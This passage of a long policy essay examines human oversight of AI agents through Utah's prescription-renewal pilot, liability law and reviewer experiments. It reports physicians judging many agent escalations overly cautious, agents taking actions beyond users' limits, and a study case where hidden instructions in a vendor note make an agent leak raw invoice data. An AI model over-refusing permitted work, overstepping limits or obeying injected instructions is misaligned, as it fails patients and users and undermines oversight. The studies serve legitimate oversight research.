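| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | More than 99% |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

Physicians who know that the agent needs 98 per cent to pass may hesitate to record a disagreement. A fixed pass mark also counts a missing blood test the same as a dangerous drug interaction. But it stops a company and a regulator from deciding, after seeing the results, that whatever the agent scored was good enough.

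### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 per cent of the time. In the other 9 per cent, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. After the second review, at least one of the two had accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. Physicians judged 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

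For every 1,000 requests, these percentages would work out roughly as follows:

- The agent recommends 720 renewals. The first physician accepts 655 of them and asks for more information on 65.
- The second physician accepts 43 of those 65, which leaves 22 that neither physician accepts.
- The agent escalates 280 requests. Physicians think it was right to do so in 193 cases and too cautious in 87.

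The 1,000 is only for illustration. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If phase one has kept to the 250 patients in the agreement and most of them made a single request, there might be only five or six renewals that neither physician accepted.

The 97 per cent figure is biased in the agent's favour because a second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. A fairer test would also send a random sample of the accepted renewals to a second physician to see how many would be questioned.

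Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91 and 97 per cent to the usual disagreement between reviewers, which is probably part of the reason. But if the first physicians had questioned renewals at random, the second physicians would have accepted about 91 per cent of the disputed cases, the same share as in the whole group. They accepted about two-thirds, so some of the disputed renewals were probably weaker than the rest.

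Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal based on the information the agent had gathered, so a case could count as agreement even if the patient had forgotten to mention a drug. Alan Smith, the chair of the state's medical board, said at its May meeting that the AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives, according to the minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

Doctronic's agreement rate, whether 91 or 97 per cent, would have been too low to advance to the next stage under Legion's threshold. The comparison is rough, because the state may count agreement differently in the two pilots, and a physician who asks for a laboratory result has not necessarily found an error.

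Other evidence from the early months is mildly reassuring. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged them unlikely to harm ordinary users. It also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

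About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare reported that the Office had by then started an independent review of the results, but it reported no findings from the review. The wider programme has kept growing. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and says two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

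### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the board that advises Utah on licensing physicians asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that judgement could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to have medical professionals review such proposals first.

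State officials refused the next day. They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many of its safeguards. They wrote that the agent asks about the same things a physician would, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. They said that neither the state nor the department had a financial interest in the outcome, and that their only interest was in finding the best policy. They also told the board that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

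The officials refused to suspend the pilot mainly because a physician was checking every renewal. That was a fair description of phase one, but the board was mostly worried about what would follow, and the defence will stop being true if the pilot goes well. The officials' reply about money has a similar gap, because it covers the state but not the company.

In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a better answer by considering what the agent would replace. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests and gives each one little attention. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The Office also cited an estimate that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and without the agent these adults may have a gap in treatment.

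The Office acknowledged weak points in this comparison, since a local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine one. It also acknowledged that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or take a free telehealth appointment, and record why they decline. It did not recommend making either compulsory, partly because that would exclude some of the patients the pilot is meant to help.

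*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, raises the concern that an agent could make the right decision on every renewal and still leave fewer people getting preventive care, an effect that agreement rates would not measure. Physicians use an expiring prescription as an occasion to bring patients in and check on their other health problems.

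The two sides have since moved closer. The board ratified its letter unanimously at a public meeting on 21 May and voted to meet with the AI office, whose director later told Fierce Healthcare that the two had formed a joint working group. Opposition from outside the state has continued. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to express concern and press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

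### The eye test that was autonomous from the start

In April 2018, eight years before the Utah pilot, the FDA authorised an AI system called IDx-DR to make a clinical decision without a physician, and it did not grant that autonomy in stages. IDx-DR checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, and no specialist has to interpret the images first.

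Before launch, the company had to show that its software worked. It tested a fixed version on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the results with an independent centre's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes. The software detected about 87 per cent of the people who needed referral and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of those who did not. The targets, set in advance, were 85 and 82.5 per cent.

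Doctronic had much less evidence before launch. The company cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, co-written by both of its founders, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug for a long-term condition, and agreement with a clinician does not prove that the system was right.

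Demanding an identical trial for renewals would be unfair. Experts can judge from a photograph whether a retina shows signs of disease, but they have no comparable reference for whether a patient should stay on an antidepressant for another 90 days. An agent that conducts interviews also meets situations that nobody thought to include in a trial. These are good reasons to keep watching an agent closely after launch, but the eye test suggests that a company could do much more of the testing before treating its first patient.

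### Proposals from Britain and from American physicians

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare came out in favour of staged authorisations in September 2026. It also advised that oversight of AI agents should mirror the way clinicians are assessed. (The next section covers what it said about clinicians' liability.)

Holding agents to the same standards as doctors would require more than Utah does. Doctors are assessed throughout their careers, so an agent would have to requalify periodically, even after years of good results. Doctors also qualify in a specialty, so an agent that had proved itself on blood pressure drugs would start again under close supervision when it moved to blood thinners. An agent's assessors, like a doctor's, should not lose money if it fails.

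The AMA, which published its own framework on 13 October 2026, has been warier of reducing physicians' involvement. When the Utah pilot began, AMA chief executive John Whyte said that AI used without physician input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A staged scheme might be compatible with his concern if each patient's own physician, rather than the company, decided when that patient's renewals no longer needed a signature, although this would not help patients who have no physician.

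### When an update changes the agent

An agent's track record is evidence about the version that produced it. If Doctronic changes the model, the instructions or the threshold for escalation, physicians may have spent months assessing a system that is no longer in use. The company's proposal describes regular updates and training on clinical outcomes, but the agreement does not require the agent to return to closer review after an update. The company needs written approval to depart from the safety protocols in its proposal, but it is unclear whether a new model would count as a departure.

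The problem is already practical. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because its physicians thought many of the escalations were too cautious. If the system approved all of those cases, the approval rate would rise from 72 to about 81 per cent, and every additional approval would be a case that the old version had escalated. The 91 per cent agreement rate would not measure how well the new version handles those cases. State officials seem aware of the danger. TechTarget quotes the Office as saying of less cautious behaviour that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

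TechTarget also reports a broader worry from Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, that once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it a great deal without facing the same scrutiny again.

Supporters of staging can answer that an update need not erase the agent's whole record. A firm could run the new version of its invoice agent on last quarter's invoices in a test copy of its accounts. If the two versions disagree on 40 invoices out of 3,000, people need to examine only those 40, plus a sample of the rest in case both versions made the same mistake. US law allows something similar for medical devices. The FDA can approve in advance a company's plan that states which changes it will make and how it will test them.

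The method works less well for the renewal agent. Doctronic could run the new version on old interviews to see whether it reaches the same decisions, but this would not show whether the new version asks good questions, because the patients in those interviews were answering the old version's questions. After a change to the interview, the agent would have to return to phase one for a time.

### Harms that a short record misses

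A serious harm that affects one patient in several hundred may not appear at all among the first 250, as calculated in a later section. Harms specific to a few drugs are even harder to detect. For example, only five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots, and one of them is aspirin. If patients requested all the drugs equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 would be taking any of the five, too few to reveal much about bleeding. In practice, patients request some drugs more often than others, so the common ones will build up a record quickly while the rarer ones have almost none.

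Some harms also appear late. A physician can agree with a renewal on the day the agent recommends it, but kidney damage may take months to show. Doctronic must tell the state about any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but a hospitalized patient has no particular reason to tell the company. The people who volunteer for a new service may also differ from those who use it later. The Office notes that it cannot yet say how safe AI renewals are in the wider population, partly because nobody knows how these users differ from other patients.

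In an accounts department, a fraudster may try to exploit the stages by sending small, genuine-looking invoices while a manager checks every payment, then sending a false one once checks become rare. The agent's record up to that point would be accurate but would give no warning, because the fraudster had not yet sent a false invoice.

One reply is that rare harms can only be found by watching patients after launch. Regulators do approve new drugs after trials with a few thousand people and learn about the rarest side effects later, but they collect reports from many hospitals and doctors, not mainly from the manufacturer. Utah could get closer to this by checking the pilot's patients against hospital and pharmacy records.

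A better reply is to let the agent advance one group of drugs at a time. Renewals of lisinopril could move to phase two once enough patients had gone through phase one, while apixaban stayed in phase one until its own record was large enough. A drug that few people take might never advance. Similarly, a firm could let its agent pay long-standing suppliers without approval while a manager continued to approve the first payment to every new one. Permanent limits on the agent, such as a ban on changing bank details, would also mean that a fraudster gained less by waiting.

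### Who gains when the agent moves up

Each phase makes the service cheaper to run. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If a physician costs $120 an hour, a two-minute review uses up the whole fee. In phase three, with one renewal in ten under review, the average review cost would fall to 40 cents per renewal. The company therefore has a strong reason to want a good record, which its own physicians produce. Even honest physicians may be inclined to read borderline cases generously.

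Some of the measures in the agreement create the same pressure. The agent's approval rate is a benchmark from phase one, and speed and customer satisfaction are added in phase three. A patient who gets tablets in five minutes will probably be happier than one who must first have a blood test, even if the test is necessary.

The state has no money at stake, but it is not neutral either. The AI office's mission includes fostering innovation, and the Utah Department of Commerce predicted that the pilot would become a national model when it announced the programme. Officials who have publicly promoted a programme may find it hard to conclude that it should stay in phase one.

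The officials have so far been more careful than this might suggest. They have kept the pilot in phase one for at least seven months and published results that were not all favourable. They also proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice disclaimer in its terms of service and exempt claims over renewals in the pilot from the terms' cap on claims, which is $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. In March, the JAMA Health Forum commentary criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation, and the state has since started one.

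That evaluation would be more convincing if physicians with no tie to Doctronic reviewed the cases before seeing what the agent recommended. They could also check part of the sample against the patients' full medical records to see whether the interview had missed anything. The state could pay them from a fee charged to every company in the programme, so that no company chose its own reviewers. The state would also need to specify in advance what result would send the agent back a phase. Currently, it can modify or cancel the pilot whenever it likes, but no particular result requires it to do either.

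## The view that organisations, not individual reviewers, must carry oversight

A physician who reviews an agent's prescription renewals rarely decides what the approval screen shows, how many cases arrive in an hour or how quickly the software company fixes a recurring mistake. Managers and engineers decide these things, often months before the first patient uses the service. Supporters of this view therefore want the organisations that build and deploy agents to carry the main duty of oversight. They would keep reviewers, but when something goes wrong they would first ask whether the organisation had given the reviewer the means to prevent it.

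Passi and Singh argue for this view in their Data & Society primer and object to products that treat the user as the safety mechanism. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh answer that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

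### Four conditions for a reviewer

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and intervention.

Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and which uses its makers did not intend. An interviewee in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) describes an algorithm that recommends fluids and an antibiotic for a patient with suspected sepsis without accounting for the patient's kidney failure, which could make the treatment fatal. A clinician who knows about this weakness can allow for it, but if the agent keeps changing, it may develop new weaknesses that the clinician does not know about.

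Observation means being able to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions. A manager who releases a supplier payment, for example, would need to see which email the account number came from. Control means being able to restrict the agent's tools and data, require confirmation for some actions and forbid others. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or reversing the agent's work before errors compound.

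Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders focused on intervention, gave some attention to control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent did, and the market often rewards products that finish work without interrupting anyone. A buyer comparing feature lists will find "approve", "pause" and "undo" on all of them and may not notice that reviewers get no guidance on when to use them.

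### One frame out of place

Much of the primer's evidence comes from the computational biology laboratory where an agent used one fruit fly to represent its whole group. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way a scientist would accept. The team sets a task, runs the agents under fixed conditions, then examines their outputs and logs.

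In another task, the agent must label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. Tracking software supplies the position of the leg tip in every video frame. The agent converts position to speed, smooths out the noise and applies a cutoff. According to the lead researcher, a leg moving at less than 20 on the speed scale is on the ground. A fly also moves its legs when grooming, so the labels are meaningful only while it is walking. The agent must therefore match its results to a second file that marks the walking frames.

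The one-frame offset described earlier can occur here because Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one. If the agent doesn't adjust for this, the code still runs without errors, but a leg that switches between stance and swing every ten frames will have one label in ten wrong.

Even a conscientious reviewer would probably miss this error if they looked only at a plot of the results. Someone who set up the work could have prevented it with a short test file whose correct labels were already known. The strongest point in favour of the organisational view is that some errors are easy to prevent in advance but nearly impossible to notice during approval.

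The evidence comes from a single laboratory, whose researchers knew their subject, had full records and had no patient waiting. It probably understates the problem for a clinician with a queue of renewals, who has less time and often less information. It may overstate the problem in business settings, because a scientific result needs a valid method, whereas a supplier who is paid the right sum on the right day has little reason to care how the agent matched the invoice. The fieldwork also didn't compare workplaces that organised oversight well with others that organised it badly, so it is better evidence that relying on individual reviewers is a problem than that organisational oversight would solve it.

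### Why the user can't simply try harder

A user could try to avoid such errors by giving fuller instructions. The laboratory team debated how detailed to make them. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper code. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent only to assemble a method the scientists had already worked out. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. An accounts department that tried to cover every part-payment, credit note and disputed invoice in its instructions would likewise lose much of the benefit of delegating.

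Checking an agent's choice afterwards is also difficult, because the records that would explain it may be scattered across the agent's plan, its memory and its calls to other software. Even then, a user may be unable to tell why the agent relaxed a constraint or changed strategy. Someone watching live has even less time, and many screens show whatever is easy to display, such as a scrolling log of tool calls. Such a log will not alert a reviewer that the agent has just accepted a false figure from one of those tools.

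### What builders and deployers would have to do

Passi and Singh divide the work between builders, who correspond roughly to providers in the AI Act, and deployers. They want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. In the invoice agent, clicking on a supplier's account number could open the email it came from. They also want builders to explain what each setting changes, so that users don't have to learn by trial and error. Builders should also fit the information to the person. An expert on a high-stakes task may need detailed traces, while a novice may do better with an alert and a simple summary.

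Before adopting an agent, deployers would have to secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment, instead of relying on the vendor's goodwill after a failure. They should decide in advance what counts as an incident, including cases where the agent reached an acceptable result by an unauthorised or unsound route. They should specify who can halt the agent, withdraw its passwords, order it to repeat a task or contest its output, and give those people time for this within their normal workload. Article 26 of the AI Act similarly requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, authority and support, but Passi and Singh would extend the idea to all agents and to whole teams and organisations.

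A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a firm with one bookkeeper will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Even banks and insurers have trouble. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said that negotiations with AI suppliers were slow because suppliers varied in how well they understood the rules that financial firms must follow. Several suggested that the Bank could bring the two industries together to agree minimum standards, which would also help firms too small to bargain for themselves.

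### Taking the blame for someone else's design

Passi and Singh warn that without such changes users become "moral crumple zones", a term they take from a 2019 article by Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the person nearest the failure can absorb the blame and protect the organisations that designed and installed the system, even if that person had no real way to prevent the harm.

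Suppose a clinic gives a physician two hours a day to review 300 renewals, or 24 seconds each. If reading the patient's interview takes two minutes, the physician can read 60 of the 300 and must either sign the other 240 unread or leave patients waiting. If the physician signs them and one goes wrong, the record will show the physician's signature but not who decided that two hours were enough.

British doctors' representatives use the phrase "liability sink" for a similar danger. In September 2026 Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the UK National Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a liability sink when AI goes wrong, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. She also agreed with the Commission that clinicians should not answer for risks they cannot realistically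 manage. Medical Protection has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but the Commission was independent and had a much wider membership.

The Commission's main remedy is for contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). Townley was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law. The government has yet to say which recommendations it will take forward. A separate response will follow, according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the page for the report published by the medicines regulator, the MHRA.

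Protecting reviewers from all blame would be a mistake too. A physician who has ten minutes and a clear warning on the screen but signs anyway has failed at a job they could have done. The organisational view is more persuasive as a rule about what to investigate first than as a general excuse for reviewers.

### When an English patient is harmed

Few courts have yet decided who pays when AI causes harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on the subject on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It is not binding, but Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*FutureProof*, 2026). The taskforce concluded that existing English law can deal with most AI harms.

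Suppose an NHS trust, one of the public bodies that run English hospitals, uses an agent to renew prescriptions. A patient mentions new dizziness, the agent treats it as minor and a hurried doctor signs the renewal. The patient faints and breaks a hip.

The patient cannot sue the agent, because AI has no legal personality. Whittaker (2026), who advised the taskforce as a member of its expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even when the employer did nothing wrong, but that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. The trust can still be vicariously liable for the doctor if the doctor used the agent carelessly.

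Whether the doctor was careless depends on what competent doctors would have done, judged from expert evidence and professional guidance. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce lists failure to "maintain appropriate human oversight" among the ways a professional might be negligent. The taskforce also thinks a professional can be negligent for not using AI, for example if a radiologist ignores an affordable and highly effective tool for finding tumours. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Those notes would help a doctor in court, but writing them would take longer than the 24 seconds in the earlier example, so a trust that wanted them would have to reduce each doctor's caseload.

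The trust also owes its patients a duty of care that it cannot hand to anyone else. If the dizziness never reached the doctor's screen because of a software defect, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. The taskforce added this point after consulting on its draft. Because of this duty, the patient can claim against the trust without first working out which company was at fault.

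The trust may then recover some of the money from the developer under a 1978 law on contributions between wrongdoers. If the damages were £200,000 and a court held the developer 60 per cent responsible, the developer would owe the trust £120,000. If the contract validly capped the developer's liability at £50,000, the trust would have to pay the remaining £150,000. NHS Resolution, which runs the health service's indemnity schemes, warns its members that agreeing to carry this risk themselves could expose them to additional liability. Its schemes cover negligence claims, subject to their terms, so the doctor is unlikely to pay the damages personally, but the schemes can't protect the doctor's reputation or registration.

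The patient must also prove that someone's carelessness caused the injury. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the careless act. If the dizziness was missing from the screen, a slow and careful doctor would also have signed, so the doctor's haste probably did not cause the fall. The question would then be who designed the screen and who accepted it. The taskforce expects experts to investigate such cases by running different prompts and scenarios through the AI, which will be harder if the developer has since replaced the model. The taskforce also suggests that courts could borrow more flexible tests from industrial disease cases when nobody can establish the exact cause.

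American law is less settled. James Hennessy, a lawyer, told Managed Healthcare Executive that there is not yet enough case law to know how courts will divide liability, but that physicians still answer to state licensing boards. Utah's waiver partly relaxes that rule for Doctronic's pilot. A patient who sued Doctronic and won could collect only what the company or its insurer could pay.

### When a payment goes to the wrong account

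Suppose an English firm's invoice agent accepts a forged change of bank details and pays a fraudster £30,000. A manager released the payment after seeing a screen that showed the account as verified. The firm will normally still owe the real supplier.

The firm's claim against the software vendor depends mainly on their contract. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that AI poses no special difficulty here, because businesses can set performance standards, divide risks and limit liability as they choose. If the vendor has limited its liability to a year's fees of £6,000 and the bank recovers nothing, the firm loses £24,000 even if the agent was badly designed. A claim against the company that made the underlying language model is even less promising. The taskforce thinks such developers will usually not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model,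 although the developer of a narrowly targeted application is more likely to be liable. Strict liability for defective products probably won't help, because the current Act covers physical goods and is unlikely to cover pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing this.

The firm may also be liable for what its agent tells other people. If the agent emails a supplier that an invoice is approved, and the supplier ships more goods in reliance on that email, the supplier might claim for negligent misrepresentation. According to Whittaker, the taskforce considers a business generally liable if it presented a chatbot as communicating on its behalf.

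For other kinds of harm, replacing a clerk with an agent can make it harder for an outsider to bring a claim. An employer pays for the harm when a clerk is negligent, but if an agent makes the same mistake, the outsider generally has to find a person who was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the agent. Good records of those decisions would make that person easier to find, but they could also help the outsider's claim against the firm that kept them.

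In both cases, English law already places most of the financial cost on organisations, while the doctor and the manager are more likely to face an investigation, a disciplinary hearing or the loss of a job. Changing liability law would not by itself stop an employer from blaming the person who clicked "approve". The employer's own rules for investigating incidents matter more, which is why Passi and Singh want organisations to write them before anything goes wrong.

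### Have regulators given up on human review?

*After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a briefing from the forecasting firm Shaping Tomorrow, is subtitled "Regulators Concede Oversight Cannot Scale to Agentic AI". The Bank of England documents behind part of this claim are more cautious and mostly record what the industry thinks.

The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025, one with British and smaller banks, one with the largest global banks and one with insurers. According to its summary, the rise of agentic AI "challenged" the concept of a human in the loop, and several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Several participants also said that existing methods "wouldn't be sustainable", an often-repeated remark that referred to how firms validate their models. The Bank did not adopt either opinion.

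A standing group of industry members and experts that advises on AI in finance has made similar comments. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' view that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record their view that this safeguard is widely used but "may not be practical in all contexts". Members suggested more wargaming, in which a firm rehearses how a system responds to unexpected events. At the same meeting, one workshop presented human review as a useful feature of a quality assurance system, and members discussed kill switches for agents that influence customers' behaviour. The minutes state that members' views do not represent those of the Bank or the Financial Conduct Authority, or indicate their future policy.

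Shaping Tomorrow also reports that American banking regulators have excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk. This leaves a gap in one set of rules, but it isn't a finding that human review has failed. According to the same briefing, one of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, still wants "human oversight embedded in workflows".

The firms know their own systems, but they also pay the reviewers and would save money with fewer of them. "Cannot keep pace" can mean either that checking every decision is possible but expensive, or that it would take more reviewers than any sensible business would hire. An agent that makes ten decisions a minute makes 4,800 in an eight-hour day. At 30 seconds each, checking them all takes 40 hours, which is a day's work for five full-time reviewers. At 1,000 decisions a minute, the firm would need 500. The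 published summaries don't give the volumes that participants had in mind, so it is unclear which situation is typical.

### Naming one person

Critics of shared responsibility worry that it leaves nobody responsible. After a bad prescription renewal, the physician can blame the caseload, the clinic can blame the software, the software company can blame the language model, and the model's developer can say it never intended this use. Each may be partly right, but the patient has no one to talk to about the mistake.

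Supporters can answer by dividing up the tasks and naming a person responsible for each, with one senior person answerable for the whole arrangement. There is a precedent in British financial regulation, where the Senior Managers regime makes named executives personally answerable for particular areas of a firm. Shaping Tomorrow argues that agents strain such schemes, which assume that a person can understand and answer for a decision. But a finance director can answer for an agent's payments without explaining why it made each one. The director needs to explain why the agent could change bank details, how many payments each reviewer handled and who could stop the agent, all of which a director can find out.

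A clinic and a firm might divide the tasks for the two agents like this:

| Task | Renewal agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent at once | Any reviewing physician | Any accounts employee |
| Restart it after a stop | Medical director | Finance director |
| Decide how many cases each reviewer handles | Medical director | Finance director |
| Change what the agent may do | Clinical safety lead | Systems manager, who cannot release payments |
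| Obtain the vendor's logs after a failure | Clinical safety lead | Systems manager |
| Answer for the whole arrangement | Medical director | Finance director |

Many people can stop the agent but only one can restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a fault that continues. In the clinic, the medical director would also need staff ready to take over urgent renewals, or a stop would leave patients without medicine.

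A grand title without any power would only create a more senior crumple zone. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns of people who remain "nominally responsible" for decisions that a system has in practice already settled, and argues that someone must keep meaningful authority. A simple test is whether the named person could switch the agent off tomorrow, accept the backlog and hire another reviewer without asking anyone's permission. (A later section describes ways to test whether reviewers themselves have the means to act.)

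The named person also has no authority outside the organisation. A medical director can't order a software company to keep an old model running or hand over its logs unless the contract allows it. The vendor therefore also needs a named person, who must tell the clinic before the model changes. In a firm with one bookkeeper, the owner would be named in every box in the table, and this would add little. Such a firm depends mostly on the builder's default settings, such as whether the agent's permission to change bank details is switched off when it arrives.

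## Do human reviewers catch an agent's errors?

Human reviewers catch many of an agent's errors, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard. In three experiments from 2026, people who checked an agent's actions or code let through between 24 and 61 per cent of the errors that researchers planted. The share depended heavily on what the reviewers could see and which checks they chose to make. Medical experiments on the subject go back further, but most test the simpler task of a doctor reading one piece of advice about one case.

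### Approving an agent's next action

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a limit the user had set. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

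The researchers divided the volunteers among four approval screens, with 20 people using each.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
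| The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). The researchers did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

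Reviewers also refused more legitimate requests with the fuller screens, which would matter more in an office, where few requests are unsafe. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe, reviewers would stop about 8 of the 10 at the rates for the last screen, but they would also refuse about 140 of the 990 legitimate ones. A firm with that many blocked payments would probably tell its reviewers to be less strict.

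In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately, another had an AI model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

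People who approved each action let through about 40 per cent of the actions that went too far, compared with about 46 per cent for the AI reviewer and about 60 per cent for people who wrote their own rules. The difference between the two human groups was 20.1 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1).

The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" instead of deciding in advance. Most of the questionable actions therefore came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 that went through. They saw only about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who approved everything, but they didn't look harder at them, as supporters of selective approval would expect them to. Yan compared whole designs, though, so some other feature of the rules may explain the result. For example, people who had just written rules may have felt that the rules had already dealt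 with the danger.

### Checking work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a series of short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. The researchers had warned participants that the automatic checks on the code covered only basic functions. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed these checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39 per cent.

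In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks, but what they did was often the wrong thing. In 23 tasks they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would show a balance other than zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they looked at it and did not realise what it meant.

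Participants were also often confident when they had missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where it survived. An accounts manager could make the same mistake by adding up an invoice twice but never checking whose bank account it names. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found a similar habit among software developers, who sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

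A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence at best. If the pattern holds, reviewers may miss many of a good agent's errors, because most of them will follow a long run of correct work.

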